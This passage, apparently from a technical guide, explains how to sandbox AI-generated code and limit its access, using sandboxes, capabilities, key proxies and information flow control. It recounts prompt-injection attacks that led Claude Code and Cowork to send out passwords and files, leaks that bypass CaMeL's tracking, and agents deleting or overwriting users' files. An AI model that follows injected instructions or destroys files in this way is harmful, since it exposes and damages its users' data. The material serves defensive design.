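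| Sandboxed frame | The browser | About as long as a small page takes to load | Part of the browser's | Charts, forms and other interfaces |

The gVisor figure is uncertain. Wang and Zheng list it for comparison but report measurements only for Sandlock and Docker. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* claims a start-up time of "milliseconds".

After the sandbox starts, the program's packages and data also have to load. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of small snapshots with common combinations of packages already loaded. Compared with existing methods, this made start-up 3 to 22 times faster and whole runs 1.3 to 3.3 times faster. This matters most for agents that run dozens of snippets a minute. Someone who wants one chart in an evening can wait a few seconds for a virtual machine, so speed is a poor reason to give her a weaker boundary.

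### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why the company uses a different sandbox in each of three products. Willison (2026), who linked to it as newly published on 30 May, welcomed it because he finds that sandboxing products are rarely documented thoroughly. The article is Anthropic's account of its own products, but it also describes several of their failures.

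On the chat website claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last for one session, and the code cannot reach the user's own computer. Anthropic's main concern here is protecting its servers and keeping each customer's data separate. These tight limits also restrict what Claude can do, since it has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files unless she supplies them.

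Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer and needs the files and tools there. Anthropic gave it a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, partly because these start quickly. Anthropic also expects developers to understand a command well enough to judge whether to allow an exception, although they approved nearly everything. Inside the sandbox, a program can read files and write within the project folder, but has no network access by default. Unless the user blocks particular folders, the program may be able to read private files, such as ten years of statements, and only the network limit stops it from sending them elsewhere.

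Cowork is a desktop product for general office work. Anthropic doesn't expect its users to read shell commands, so it decided they need a boundary that is always on and doesn't depend on their judgement. Cowork therefore runs code in a full virtual machine that can access a folder the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder. The user's passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine. Anthropic offers three levels of access to a folder: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. A link inside the chosen folder can point to a file outside it, so the host has to follow any links before it checks a path.

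In the first version of Cowork, the agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs in it, so a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's approval can get a command to run without the sandbox.

Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent out of the virtual machine, because all of Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Code the agent writes still runs inside, and the company says the change had little effect on security. Anthropic also moved out locally installed tool servers, add-ons that give the agent new functions, and now treats them like any other software the user installs. So a third-party charting component runs inside the virtual machine if the model includes it in a program, but outside if the user installs it as a tool server.

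The strong boundary also keeps security software out. Companies that monitor employees' computers found that their tools could not see inside Cowork's virtual machine, and so far Anthropic offers them only activity logs to collect afterwards.

The trip-budget user is more like Cowork's users than Claude Code's. She can't judge a command, so a sandbox that relies on her to approve exceptions would give her little protection. Even people who write software often go without a sandbox. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 people who use coding agents, fewer than 40 per cent ran the agents in a sandbox, though he recruited many of the respondents through his own contacts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six popular coding agents. Three left the sandbox off by default, two turned it on but offered to rerun a failed command without it, and one had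 no sandbox.

### Why file limits and network limits are both necessary

Prasakis distinguishes between a sandbox's boundary with the host, which protects the computer and the files the user has not shared, and its boundary with the network, which protects the data she has put inside. A virtual machine that contains all her bank statements and has an open internet connection protects her laptop very well, but it does not stop a program inside it from sending the statements out.

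The limits on file and network access also depend on each other. As Anthropic explained when it introduced Claude Code's sandbox, a program with unrestricted network access can send away any private file it can read. A program that can change files anywhere can escape the sandbox and regain network access, for example by adding a line to a script that the computer runs outside any sandbox at the next login.

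Anthropic tested an attack with neither file nor network limits in the way. In February 2026, one of its researchers sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run a prompt in Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's own defences had little to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Either a file limit that kept the passwords out of reach or a network limit that blocked the address would have stopped the theft. A host that sets both still has some protection if it gets one wrong.

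### The trip budget with one destination allowed

The trip-budget program cannot fetch exchange rates with the network closed. If the host has no table of rates to give it, the obvious compromise is an allow-list (a list of permitted destinations) containing only the exchange-rate service.

The program now sends the service a request for the value of the baht on 14 March, and the proxy allows it. The charting component can send the same service a request with an account number in an extra field, and the proxy allows that too because the destination is the same. The proxy usually can't detect the account number, because web requests are normally encrypted and it checks only the destination.

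Wang and Zheng's sandbox can also check which page of a site a request is for, but it can check encrypted requests only if the program accepts a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt them. The host could then allow only requests that contain a currency and a date. A malicious component could still leak the account number by choosing currencies and dates that encode it across a series of valid requests.

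How much the leak matters depends on who can read the data sent. If the component's author has no connection to the exchange-rate service, the account number ends up in a stranger's logs, which is a loss of privacy but doesn't help the author much. The danger is greater when anyone can open an account at the permitted destination.

This happened with Cowork, which has to reach Anthropic's servers to work. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the domain was approved, and nothing in the virtual machine had malfunctioned.

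Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which accepts only requests that carry the key issued to that machine. Anthropic's servers could not have made this check, because a request from Cowork looks the same to them as one from any other customer. The company now treats each entry on an allow-list as permission to use every function at that domain. By that standard, it is fairly safe to allow a service that takes a date and returns a number, but dangerous to allow a cloud drive or a mail provider.

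Wang and Zheng suggest splitting a task into stages with different limits. For the trip budget, one stage could have network access but no private data. It would download all of March's exchange rates and pass them to a second stage, which has the bank statements but no network access. This works because the second stage doesn't have to send anything back to the first. If the exchange-rate service required a separate request for each payment, the second stage would have to send out dates and currencies, and it could hide other information among them. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that their sandbox limits what each stage can do but not what it passes on, and that the developer has to find a safe way to divide the task.

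Replacing the process sandbox with gVisor or a virtual machine would not solve this problem. All of these sandboxes control where a program can send data, but not which data it sends. If the allow-list permits an address, the program can send an account number there as well as a date.

### Damage inside the permitted area

A sandbox also does not protect the files it lets a program change. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and 207 of these described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents overwrote files in 44 per cent of the 207 cases, deleted them in 39 per cent and leaked secrets in 17 per cent. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42 per cent of cases, and in the rest it stayed inside, where a sandbox limited to that folder would have allowed it. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40 per cent involved some permanent loss.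 The reports are mostly complaints that people chose to post, so they cannot show how often such accidents happen.

Some agents made simple mistakes, such as deleting files that the user had asked them to archive. One tried to remove a file named "~" and erased the user's home folder, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. The trip-budget program could make a similar mistake when it removes duplicate booking emails.

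The simplest protection is to make files read-only, which suits the bank statements. But the user also wants to move a dinner to another category, so the program has to save something. The host can allow this with copy-on-write. The program appears to change the original file, but the system stores the changed version separately and shows it to the program from then on. The original stays the same until somebody accepts the change. When a program ends, Sandlock can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection.

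Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that does this for a whole session. When the agent finishes, the user sees which files it added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the result. The agent cannot make that decision. By default, YoloFS also records a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and return to an earlier snapshot.

With YoloFS, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the agent took the changes for part of the task, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less. In the trip budget example, a user reviewing the changes would easily understand that the program had deleted a hotel's email, but could not tell whether the new categories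 were right just from seeing that it had changed the category file.

A host can save the state of the system before the program runs and restore it if something goes wrong, instead of holding changes back. *DeltaBox* (2026) compares ways to do this. A snapshot of the file system takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to make and up to a second to restore, but it does not include the memory of running programs. A snapshot of a Firecracker virtual machine includes that memory but not the files, and takes between 200 milliseconds and 2 seconds. Restoring only one of the two can leave a program working from memory that no longer matches its files. This matters for an agent in the middle of a long task, but the trip-budget program can start again from the beginning.

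The host also needs a rule for when to restore a snapshot. The system in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) takes a snapshot before any command that might change something, restores it if the command returns an error and otherwise discards it. This undoes a failed installation. But if a program mistakenly deletes the only copy of an email, the deletion succeeds without an error, so the system would discard the snapshot needed to recover the email. The host needs to keep snapshots long enough for the user to notice such mistakes.

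Restoring a snapshot of the user's computer can't undo what a program has done elsewhere. *AgentRewind* (2026), another system for reversing an agent's actions, lists network requests and calls to outside services among the effects that remain after a rewind. The user's mailbox is probably on her provider's server, so if the program deletes or sends a message there, restoring her laptop won't reverse it. Giving the program a downloaded copy of the thirty booking emails would be safer.

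Wang and Zheng propose holding outgoing web requests until the host has accepted the program's other changes. That could work for an email sent at the end of the run, but not for the request for exchange rates, because the program needs the rates before it can finish. The user cannot take back a request containing her account number once it has gone out.

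## How can a program be given only the access its task needs?

The trip-budget program needs only an exchange rate for each foreign currency, but an allow-list can only give it access to a whole web service. The host could instead contact the service itself and give the program a function that takes a currency code and returns a rate. The program would then have no address to contact and no request in which to hide an account number.

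Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege, every program should run with the fewest rights its job requires. Ordinary computers make this hard because they give a program the rights of the person who starts it. A capability is a reference that carries a right, and the host can give it to one program, or to one part of a program, and withhold it from the rest. Habitat Chronicles (2017) points out that engineers also use "capability" to mean anything a system can do, but the word is used here only in the first sense.

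### Access lists and capabilities

Most operating systems keep an access list for each file that names the people who may read or change it. The kernel checks whether the person who started a program is on the list. The charting component, the code that adds up the payments and the user's own spreadsheet all run under her account, so the kernel gives all three the same access.

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed an alternative in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), which introduced the term "capability". In their design, every running computation has its own list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a stored file, and states what the computation may do with it. The system keeps the list where the program cannot edit it. To use an object, the program picks its entry from the list, and it cannot refer to an object that isn't on the list.

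When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a handle that is already, in effect, a capability, because the program can keep reading through it without another check on who the user is. A host could open the March statement itself and pass the program only the handle. To limit the program to that file, a sandbox must first stop it from opening other files by name.

Saltzer and Schroeder saw advantages in both approaches. An access list shows a file's owner who may open it, and she can withdraw access by deleting a name. Capabilities make it easy to see what one program can reach but harder to find everyone who can reach one file, since a holder may have passed on copies of the reference. When nobody has read a program, knowing what it can reach is more useful than knowing who can reach a given file.

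### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a failure of access lists at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to a system folder because it stored usage statistics there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the system checked only the compiler's permissions.

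Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and had no way to determine whose rights it was using. The file name specified where to write, but not whose rights permitted the write. In a capability system, the user would have had to pass the compiler a reference to the output file, and she could not have passed one for the billing file because she had none.

The trip-budget program could fail in the same way. Suppose a booking email gives the file name of the user's tax return as the location of its receipt. A program that opens whatever file the email names will read the tax return, even though the sender has no access to it. If the program has only references to the statement and the booking emails, it cannot open the tax return, because a file name alone does not grant access.

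Prompt injection is a similar confusion, in which a stranger uses the model's access through text that the model reads. Capabilities only partly prevent it. If the model legitimately holds one reference to the user's mail and another for sending messages, a malicious email can still cause it to send the mail to the wrong person.

### The trip budget's access, rewritten

The following pseudocode shows the program's access before and after the host narrows it.

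```
# Before
run(trip_budget, files = ALL, network = ALL)

# After
march      = read_only(bank.statement("March"))
bookings   = read_only_copies(mail.selected_messages)
categories = new_file("trip categories")

function rate(currency):
    if currency is not in KNOWN_CODES: refuse
    return host_rates.average(currency, "March")

run(trip_budget, march, bookings, categories, rate)
```

A program limited to one month can't read the other ten years of statements. If the statement is read-only, a bug in the program can't alter it. Giving the program copies of the booking emails instead of access to the mailbox prevents it from reading other messages, including any password-reset links, and from sending or deleting messages. The program can write only to the new file, where it records that the user moved a dinner to another category.

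The program gets the `rate` function instead of internet access. It can't contact any outside destination, including the exchange-rate service, because it communicates only with the host. The function also fixes the month, so the program can't reveal the date of a payment. This makes the result a little less accurate, since an average for March will differ slightly from the rate on the day. The exchange-rate service receives no information about the user if the host looks up rates in a downloaded table, but if the host passes each request on, the choice of currencies can still leak a little information.

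Without the check against known currency codes, the function might paste any text it receives into a web address, and a component could leak an account number by passing it as a currency code. Whoever writes such a function has to get it right, but it is a few lines long and every program that needs exchange rates can use it.

### Passing rights inside a program

The charting component needs even less access than the program around it, because a list of daily totals is enough for it to work. In most programming languages, however, passing it only that list doesn't limit its access, because the component can load the standard file library itself.

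Mark Miller's dissertation *Robust Composition* (2006) sets out the object-capability model, in which a reference to an object is the right to use it. Code can have a reference because it started with one, created the object, or received the reference from other code that held it. The language must not let code forge references or get powerful objects from a global store. A reader can then work out the most the charting component could do by looking at what the program passes to it, without reading the component's own code.

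JavaScript doesn't meet these conditions by default. Scripts on a page share built-in objects, such as the functions for handling lists, and any script can replace them. A hostile charting component could replace a list function with one that copies any data the rest of the program passes to it. Hardened JavaScript, which the link collection *awesome ocap* describes as a mode for safe plug-ins, prevents this by freezing the shared objects.

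Another approach is to wrap each object that passes in or out of the sandbox and check how the program uses it. *SandTrap* (2021), by Ahmadpanah, Hedin and colleagues, does this for scripts on automation services, which connect people's accounts, for example by saving email attachments to a cloud drive. The team had shown that third-party scripts on two such services, IFTTT and Zapier, could steal other users' data. SandTrap runs each script in a separate JavaScript context, and each wrapper checks a policy before it lets the script read a value or call a function. A policy can allow a whole module or only particular functions and values. The team adapted SandTrap to IFTTT, Zapier and the open-source tool Node-RED and found the slowdown tolerable.

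### Narrowing, revoking and granting access

The read-only statement is an example of narrowing a capability. The host holds a reference that allows both reading and writing, wraps it in an object that allows only reading, and gives the program the wrapper. Web links can also be narrowed. In CryptPad, an encrypted document service, anyone with a document's secret edit link can change the document, and can also derive a link that only allows viewing.

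Access tokens for online services are usually much cruder. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, an article from the hosting company Fly.io, compares an ordinary token to an all-access pass for its user and points out how alarming that is for a bank account. Macaroons, a design from Google, are tokens that a holder can narrow without going back to the issuer. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a signature s₀ for the token. To add the restriction "March only", the holder computes

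s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "March only")

and passes on s₁ in place of s₀. HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with a message and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The program can add further restrictions to its token in the same way, but it can't remove "March only" because it would need s₀. The issuer knows the secret key, so it can repeat the calculation and check every restriction. The user's bank would have to support macaroons for this to help with her statements.

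Some restrictions are too complicated for a short condition. *Secure Abstraction with Code Capabilities* (2012) puts small pieces of JavaScript inside cryptographically protected certificates, so that the capability includes the code that determines what it permits. These capabilities could also be revoked. The system was part of a sports-analytics application that ran across several clouds.

The host can make a capability revocable by giving the program a reference to a forwarder, a small object that passes each request on to the statement. When the program finishes, the host switches off the forwarder, and every copy of the reference stops working, including copies the host hasn't tracked. The host still can't take back anything the program has already read.

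The user can grant a capability through normal use of the program. *Smalltalk and capabilities* recommends transferring access through an unambiguous act by the user. Its example, taken from an introduction by Chip Morningstar, is a word processor that starts with no access to anything outside itself. When the user wants to open a document, the system shows her a list of files that the word processor can't see. The word processor receives a reference only to the document she picks. Picking the file also grants access to it, so no permission prompt is needed. Some Linux desktops already do this for sandboxed apps.

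This works very well for the trip budget's bank statement but less well for the thirty booking emails. Few people will pick out thirty messages one at a time, and a user in a hurry may select the whole inbox. The host could show her the messages from airlines and hotels and let her accept them as a group.

### From keys to capabilities

Much private data is in online accounts, and a program needs a secret key or token to reach it. Jeremy Morrell's *Extensible Software in the age of LLMs* (2026) discusses how a web application can let users add model-written features. According to BMC (2026), the essay also covers the components Cloudflare offers for this. Morrell first considers giving the program a key, then hiding the key behind a proxy, and finally giving the program capabilities instead.

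Giving the program the key is easiest for the developer. The host puts it in a variable, and the program includes it in each request to the bank. But the charting component can read the variable too. If it sends the key out, whoever receives it can use the account from anywhere until somebody cancels the key.

A proxy can keep the key out of the program's reach. Willison (2026) describes this approach in Deno Sandbox, a hosted service for running untrusted code. The developer gives the service the key and a list of hosts that may receive it. Inside the sandbox, the program sees only a placeholder, which it puts in its requests in place of the key. Those requests pass through a proxy outside the sandbox. According to Deno's documentation, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only in requests to an approved host, so a component that sends the placeholder to its author does not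 reveal the key. Willison later included the same mechanism in sandbox servers that he released for coding agents.

dvergr's *Boundary secret injection*, the documentation of a similar system, adds a check in the other direction. Its proxy also removes the real key from any response, since a service that repeats the key in an error message would otherwise reveal it to the program. The documentation acknowledges that the program can still use a key it can't read. If the bank's key allows payments, a hostile component can send a payment request with the placeholder, and the proxy will helpfully fill in the key.

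Swapping keys also would not have stopped the file theft from Anthropic's Cowork, because the attacker there supplied a key of his own.

A proxy can apply stricter rules to what it forwards. Cloudflare notes that a custom proxy can impose fine-grained rules even when the service behind it has poor permission controls, but that intercepting all of a sandbox's traffic is difficult, as is keeping the proxy fast and easy to program. The bank's proxy, for instance, could forward requests to read the March statement and refuse everything else. A developer who writes that rule has already described the one operation the program needs, and might as well offer that operation directly.

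With direct capabilities, the program receives an object with a function such as "get March transactions", but not the key or the bank's address. The host's code adds the key and makes the request. The program has no function for making payments, so no rule is needed to forbid them. Morrell considers Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers (the isolates that Varda and colleagues describe) the main product that works this way so far. But somebody has to write these functions for every service, whereas a proxy that swaps keys works with almost any service that accepts a key.

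### Checking generated code with a compiler

A sandbox catches a forbidden action only when the program attempts it, and by then the program may have made other changes. A compiler can check the whole program before it starts. convolv.es (2024) proposed checking each software extension's code this way against the capabilities available to it. The goal was to avoid the problems of old Firefox extensions, which gave users great freedom but also let in malware.

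*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to code that a model writes while a program is running. It uses Scala, a programming language whose compiler can track capabilities. The developer leaves a gap in the program and describes in ordinary language what belongs there. The gap also has a type, such as "a list of whole numbers". When the running program reaches the gap, the model receives the description, the type, the surrounding code and a list of the names it may use. The compiler then checks the model's code as if the developer had typed it there. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a set number of times.

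The model's code can use only the names visible at the gap. If these include `march` and `rate` but nothing that gives access to the mailbox, code that tries to read mail doesn't compile. An optional feature called capture checking also records in each value's type which capabilities the value can use. In one of the paper's examples, code may read files only within a certain block. The compiler accepts generated code that reads a file and returns the text, but rejects code that returns a function for reading files later, because that function could be used to read files outside the block.

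LACUNA's compiler accepts or rejects each piece of generated code as a whole. In another example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns a sentence instead of the required number. Many systems would subtract the 50 before detecting the error, but LACUNA never runs the code, so the balance stays at 100.

Generated code could get around these checks with reflection, which finds functions by name while the program runs, or by starting a separate program outside Scala. Scala's safe mode forbids both. Zhao and colleagues recommend it and warn that, without it, generated code is as untrustworthy as any other. The compiler doesn't limit running time or memory, so the host still needs something outside the language to stop a program that never finishes.

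The team tested the checks on about 400 combinations of surrounding code and generated code, some valid and some with typical mistakes. The compiler handled all of them correctly. They wrote these cases themselves, so the result shows that the system works as designed but not whether it would withstand a determined attacker.

They also ran attacks from AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which the data an agent reads contains planted instructions. Each agent had only the capabilities its task required. Across two models, the attacker succeeded in 8 of 1,898 trials, and in none of the 288 that involved banking. Two comparable systems, CaMeL and TACIT, had one successful attack each in the same number of trials, according to their own papers. The comparison doesn't include an unprotected agent, so it is unclear how many attacks would have failed even without the capability limits. Zhao and colleagues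 point out that their design doesn't prevent an attacker from misusing a capability the task needs.

This protection makes it harder for the model to finish its work. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, LACUNA with DeepSeek's V4 Flash model solved 76.0 per cent of 392 tasks, while a conventional agent with the same model solved 90.0 per cent. The gap was 14 points overall and 22 points in the retail tasks, although Zhao and colleagues describe the two as "on par". With a weaker Gemini model, LACUNA solved 29.1 per cent and the conventional agent 33.2 per cent.

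Part of the difficulty is writing Scala that compiles. The compiler rejected 22.4 per cent of the DeepSeek model's attempts on retail tasks and 89 per cent of the Gemini model's on telecommunications tasks. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models' training data contains much less Scala than Python. A rejected attempt takes time and money but can't do harm, so someone who wants a trip budget may accept waiting a few extra seconds, though she would be less happy if the model stopped without producing one.

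### Access that outlives its purpose

A program or agent may need access for only part of its task. For example, a model writing the trip-budget program might open a few booking emails to learn their format and then not need the mailbox again. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase to mean temporary access that remains available after the reason for it has ended.

Portico is a system that checks every request a coding agent makes to its tools. Someone first writes a contract for the task, listing the access the agent has at the start, what it may request later and which events end that later access. In the main example, an agent that has to add a time limit to a program starts with access to one source file, its test and the command that runs the test. When the agent asks for a second source file, Portico finds a matching rule in the contract and issues temporary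 handles for reading and changing that file. Once the tests pass, Portico withdraws the handles. If the agent tries to use an old handle again, Portico refuses before anything happens. It also refuses a request to read some packaging notes, because the contract doesn't mention them.

The agent can't reopen access by giving a persuasive reason. Portico grants new access only after a trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase. This matters if an attacker's email has steered the model, because the model's reasons for needing access may then come from the attacker.

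Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Portico refused all ten attempts to use access that should have ended, while the other version allowed all ten. In a separate test of writing to files after access had expired, Portico allowed none of six attempts and the other version allowed all six. The other version was certain to fail both tests because it never withdrew access. The useful finding is that both versions did equally well on the tasks, so withdrawing access did not get in the way of the work. These tests don't measure how often agents misuse old access when nobody prompts them to.

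Showing the agent fewer options also helped. In a four-part test, Santos-Grueiro let the agent propose a wider range of actions while Portico enforced the same limits. The agent carried out no forbidden action in either case, but Portico blocked 84 proposals with the wider range, compared with 67 with the narrower one.

Anything a model has read stays in its conversation after its access is withdrawn, and Santos-Grueiro's design deliberately doesn't remove it. If the model has read the booking emails, withdrawing its access to the mailbox prevents it from reading or deleting more of them, but it can still repeat their contents in any message it is allowed to send.

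The same issue arises over a longer period with the trip-budget program, which the user may open again next year, after its charting component has been updated. If last year's access to her statement has expired, the updated component can't read the statement until she picks the file again, which takes a few seconds.

### Later use and the choice of grants

If the user wants the program to email the chart to the friend she travelled with, it needs both the March statement and the right to send that friend one message. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow the program to send the entire statement. Capabilities control whether the program may read the statement and write to the friend, but not what the message may contain.

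The host can reduce the risk by splitting the program in two. One part reads the statement and produces daily totals, and the other receives the totals and is allowed to send the message. Something still has to check what passes between the parts, as with the stages Wang and Zheng suggest, because a hostile first part can hide an account number in the totals.

LACUNA can also restrict the use of data after a program has received it. The host puts the statement in a wrapper that the TACIT system introduced. Code can work on the contents only through functions that hold no capabilities, so it can't write a file, contact a server or print anything. Each result goes back into a wrapper. A model can also help, provided it runs on the user's own device and the generated code follows the same rule. The restriction stays with the data, much as a label does in information flow control. The program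 could add up the payments inside the wrapper, but a trusted part of the host would have to take out the total and show it to the user.

Someone also has to choose the grants. Zhao and colleagues leave this to the developer and acknowledge that a gap with unnecessary capabilities is open to attack again. Portico enforces whatever contract it receives, even a careless one. Both approaches rely on a developer who understands the task, but the trip-budget program has only a user and a model.

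The user's choice of files can supply some of the grants, and the maker of the host can provide functions such as `rate`. SandTrap can generate a first policy automatically, but if a hostile component contacts its author while the system is learning what the script needs, the draft policy may permit that connection. A model could also propose the grants, preferably before it has read any of the user's mail, because an email that can influence the code can also influence the proposal. There is still much less to check in the grants than in the code. The trip budget's grants fit in about ten lines, including the whole `rate` function, while the program and its charting component may run to thousands.

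## How can rules follow the data through a program?

Information flow control can control what the trip-budget program puts in a message it is allowed to send, which capabilities can't do. It labels private data and copies those labels to every result that depends on the data. The program can then have both private data and a network connection, because reading the statement changes what it may send.

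### Labels and how they combine

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about the company's prototypes for AI agents, gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. An email from Priya contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't yet entitled to see them. The agent reads both emails and drafts a reply to Marco.

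The label on each email lists the people who may read it. The draft could contain something from either email, so only people on both lists may read it:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the draft to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, his name would be on both lists and the agent could send the reply. The rule doesn't depend on what the draft says, so it would also hold back a reply that only suggested lunch.

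Microsoft's rule is a case of the lattice model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. A lattice is a set of labels with an order, in which ℓ ⊑ m means that data with label ℓ may flow to a place with label m. Any two labels have a join, ℓ ⊔ m, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Two rules then cover the whole program:

label of a result = join of the labels of everything that influenced it

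data may go to a destination only if label(data) ⊑ label(destination)

When a label is a list of permitted readers, data may flow to another label only if everyone on the new list is also on the old one. Combined data gets the join of its sources' labels, which is the list of readers they have in common, so combining data can make a label stricter but never looser.

The same rules apply to trust, so if a program combines trusted and untrusted data, the result is untrusted. Microsoft describes an attack in which a stranger posts a request in a public code repository for an agent to copy material from a private repository into a public comment. An agent that has read both repositories is labeled both untrusted and private, and the policy forbids it to post in public. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can finish without interruption.

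Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov added owners to labels in 1997 so that people who don't fully trust each other can share data. Each owner of the data keeps a separate list of readers, and only people on every list may read it. In *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control* (1999), Myers cites the growing use of downloaded programs as a reason for interest in such protection.

Suppose the friend who went on the trip shares a record of what she paid with the user. A combined total then has two owners, each with a list of allowed readers. The user's reader list contains only herself, and the friend's contains both of them, so only the user can see the total. The user can let her friend see it too by adding her to the user's reader list. But she can't publish the total, because that would also require changing the friend's reader list, which only the friend can do.

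### Explicit and implicit flows

In an explicit flow, the program copies private data from one variable to another until it reaches a way out:

```
balance = march.closing_balance
ref = balance
request = "THB?ref=" + ref
send(rate_service, request)
```

The host labels `balance` as readable only by the user, and each assignment passes that label on. By the last line, `request` has the label too, so the host blocks it.

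In an implicit flow, the information passes through a decision:

```
rich = false
if balance > 10000:
    rich = true
send(rate_service, rich)
```

The program sends the exchange-rate service only the word "true" or "false", but that word reveals whether the user has more than 10,000 in the bank, even though no line copies the balance. According to *Information-Flow Control, A Deep Dive with Keleusma* (2026), a tutorial on a programming language with built-in labels, the usual tracking libraries follow explicit flows well but tend to miss implicit ones.

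The standard remedy is to label the program's position as well as its data. Once the program branches on the balance, everything it does inside the branch takes the balance's label. If the account holds 11,000, `rich` becomes private on the third line and the host blocks the message. But if it holds 9,000, the program skips the third line, so a tracker that only follows the program as it runs has no assignment to label. `rich` stays public and the service receives "false".

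A second variable makes the leak work for either balance:

```
quiet = true
rich = true
if balance > 10000: quiet = false
if quiet: rich = false
send(rate_service, rich)
```

If the account holds 11,000, the program sets `quiet` to false, skips the change to `rich` and sends "true". If it holds 9,000, the program sends "false". `rich` is public in both cases, so the host's check passes. Researchers have known this trick since the 1970s. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that it still works against CaMeL, a leading defence for AI agents.

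A checker that analyzes the whole program before it runs can detect that `rich` depends on the balance whichever branch runs. A tracker that works during the run can instead stop the program before it changes a public variable inside a private branch. With 11,000 in the account, the program stops at the third line. The service still learns whether the balance is low, because it receives a message only in that case.

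One yes-or-no answer may be tolerable, but a program that can run repeatedly could test whether a balance is above a different threshold each time. About twenty runs are enough to find any balance below a million to the nearest whole unit. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracker runs inside an ordinary retry loop that carries no labels, so an attacker could use the retries to extract a secret one bit at a time.

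### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined what it means for a system to have no such leaks. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. For a program P with a private input x and a public input y, the condition, called noninterference, is

for all x, x′ and y:  public(P(x, y)) = public(P(x′, y))

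where public(…) is the part of the output that outsiders can see. In words, changing the private input must not change anything an outsider sees. With more than two labels, the condition must hold for every possible observer. If two inputs look the same to Marco, the outputs must look the same to Marco as well.

The program with `rich` fails because balances of 9,000 and 11,000 produce different messages. A trip-budget program that downloads the full table of exchange rates passes because it makes the same request whatever the statement contains. A version that requests the baht rate only if the user spent baht fails, even though that is a sensible way to write the program.

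Noninterference compares two runs, so watching a single run can't confirm it. Researchers have to prove it from the rules of the programming language or the tracker. They usually prove a weaker version, termination-insensitive noninterference, which compares only runs that finish. This version permits the leak that remains when a tracker stops the program at a private branch.

### Labelling the trip-budget program

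Suppose the host tracks labels and the program requests exchange rates one payment at a time. The charting component is hostile and adds an account number to one of the requests.

| Step | Who may read the result | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The host opens the March statement | The user | Yes |
| The host opens a booking email | The user and the hotel | No |
| The program matches a payment to the booking | The user | No |
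| The program extracts the currency and date | The user | No |
| The charting component adds an account number | The user | No |
| The program tries to send all this to the exchange-rate service | The user | No |

Before the last step, the host compares the label with the destination. The service's operator is not among the permitted readers, so the host blocks the request. It would also block a component that encoded the account number as a series of valid currencies and dates, because those choices depend on the account number and so carry its label. An allow-list would let them through.

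The host would have blocked the request even without the account number, because "THB, 14 March" also came from the statement and the label doesn't show that it is less sensitive. The program can still put the chart on the user's screen because she is a permitted reader. It can also download the whole table of rates if it does so before any private data has influenced what it does. Otherwise, the user has to authorise the release of the currencies and dates, a deliberate loosening of the rules known as declassification.

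The last column matters if the program tries to change something. The host can require trusted data for any action that deletes email or makes a payment. The program then couldn't delete a "duplicate" booking based on a hotel's email.

### When a model reads the data

The host can follow labels through ordinary code because it sees which values go into each step. With a language model, any word in the conversation might influence any word of the answer, so the answer has to take the labels of everything the model has read in that conversation, including irrelevant material.

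Suppose the trip-budget program uses one conversation to extract prices from thirty booking emails. After the first email, the model's output can be sent only to the user and that hotel. After an email from a second hotel, it can be sent only to the user, since neither hotel is allowed to read the other's correspondence. The model then needs her approval even to confirm an arrival time with the first hotel. Its output is also untrusted, so it can't trigger any action that requires trusted data. Microsoft and GitHub's experimental version of the Copilot command-line agent keeps a single label of this kind and updates it after every tool result.

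Labels also spread when code fails. If generated code crashes while reading an email, the model needs the error message to correct the code. But the message may contain part of the email, so it gets the email's label, and so does the model's next version of the code. Garby and colleagues avoid this by having their test agent practise on made-up data until its code works, so that it can learn from its errors before it reads anything private or untrusted.

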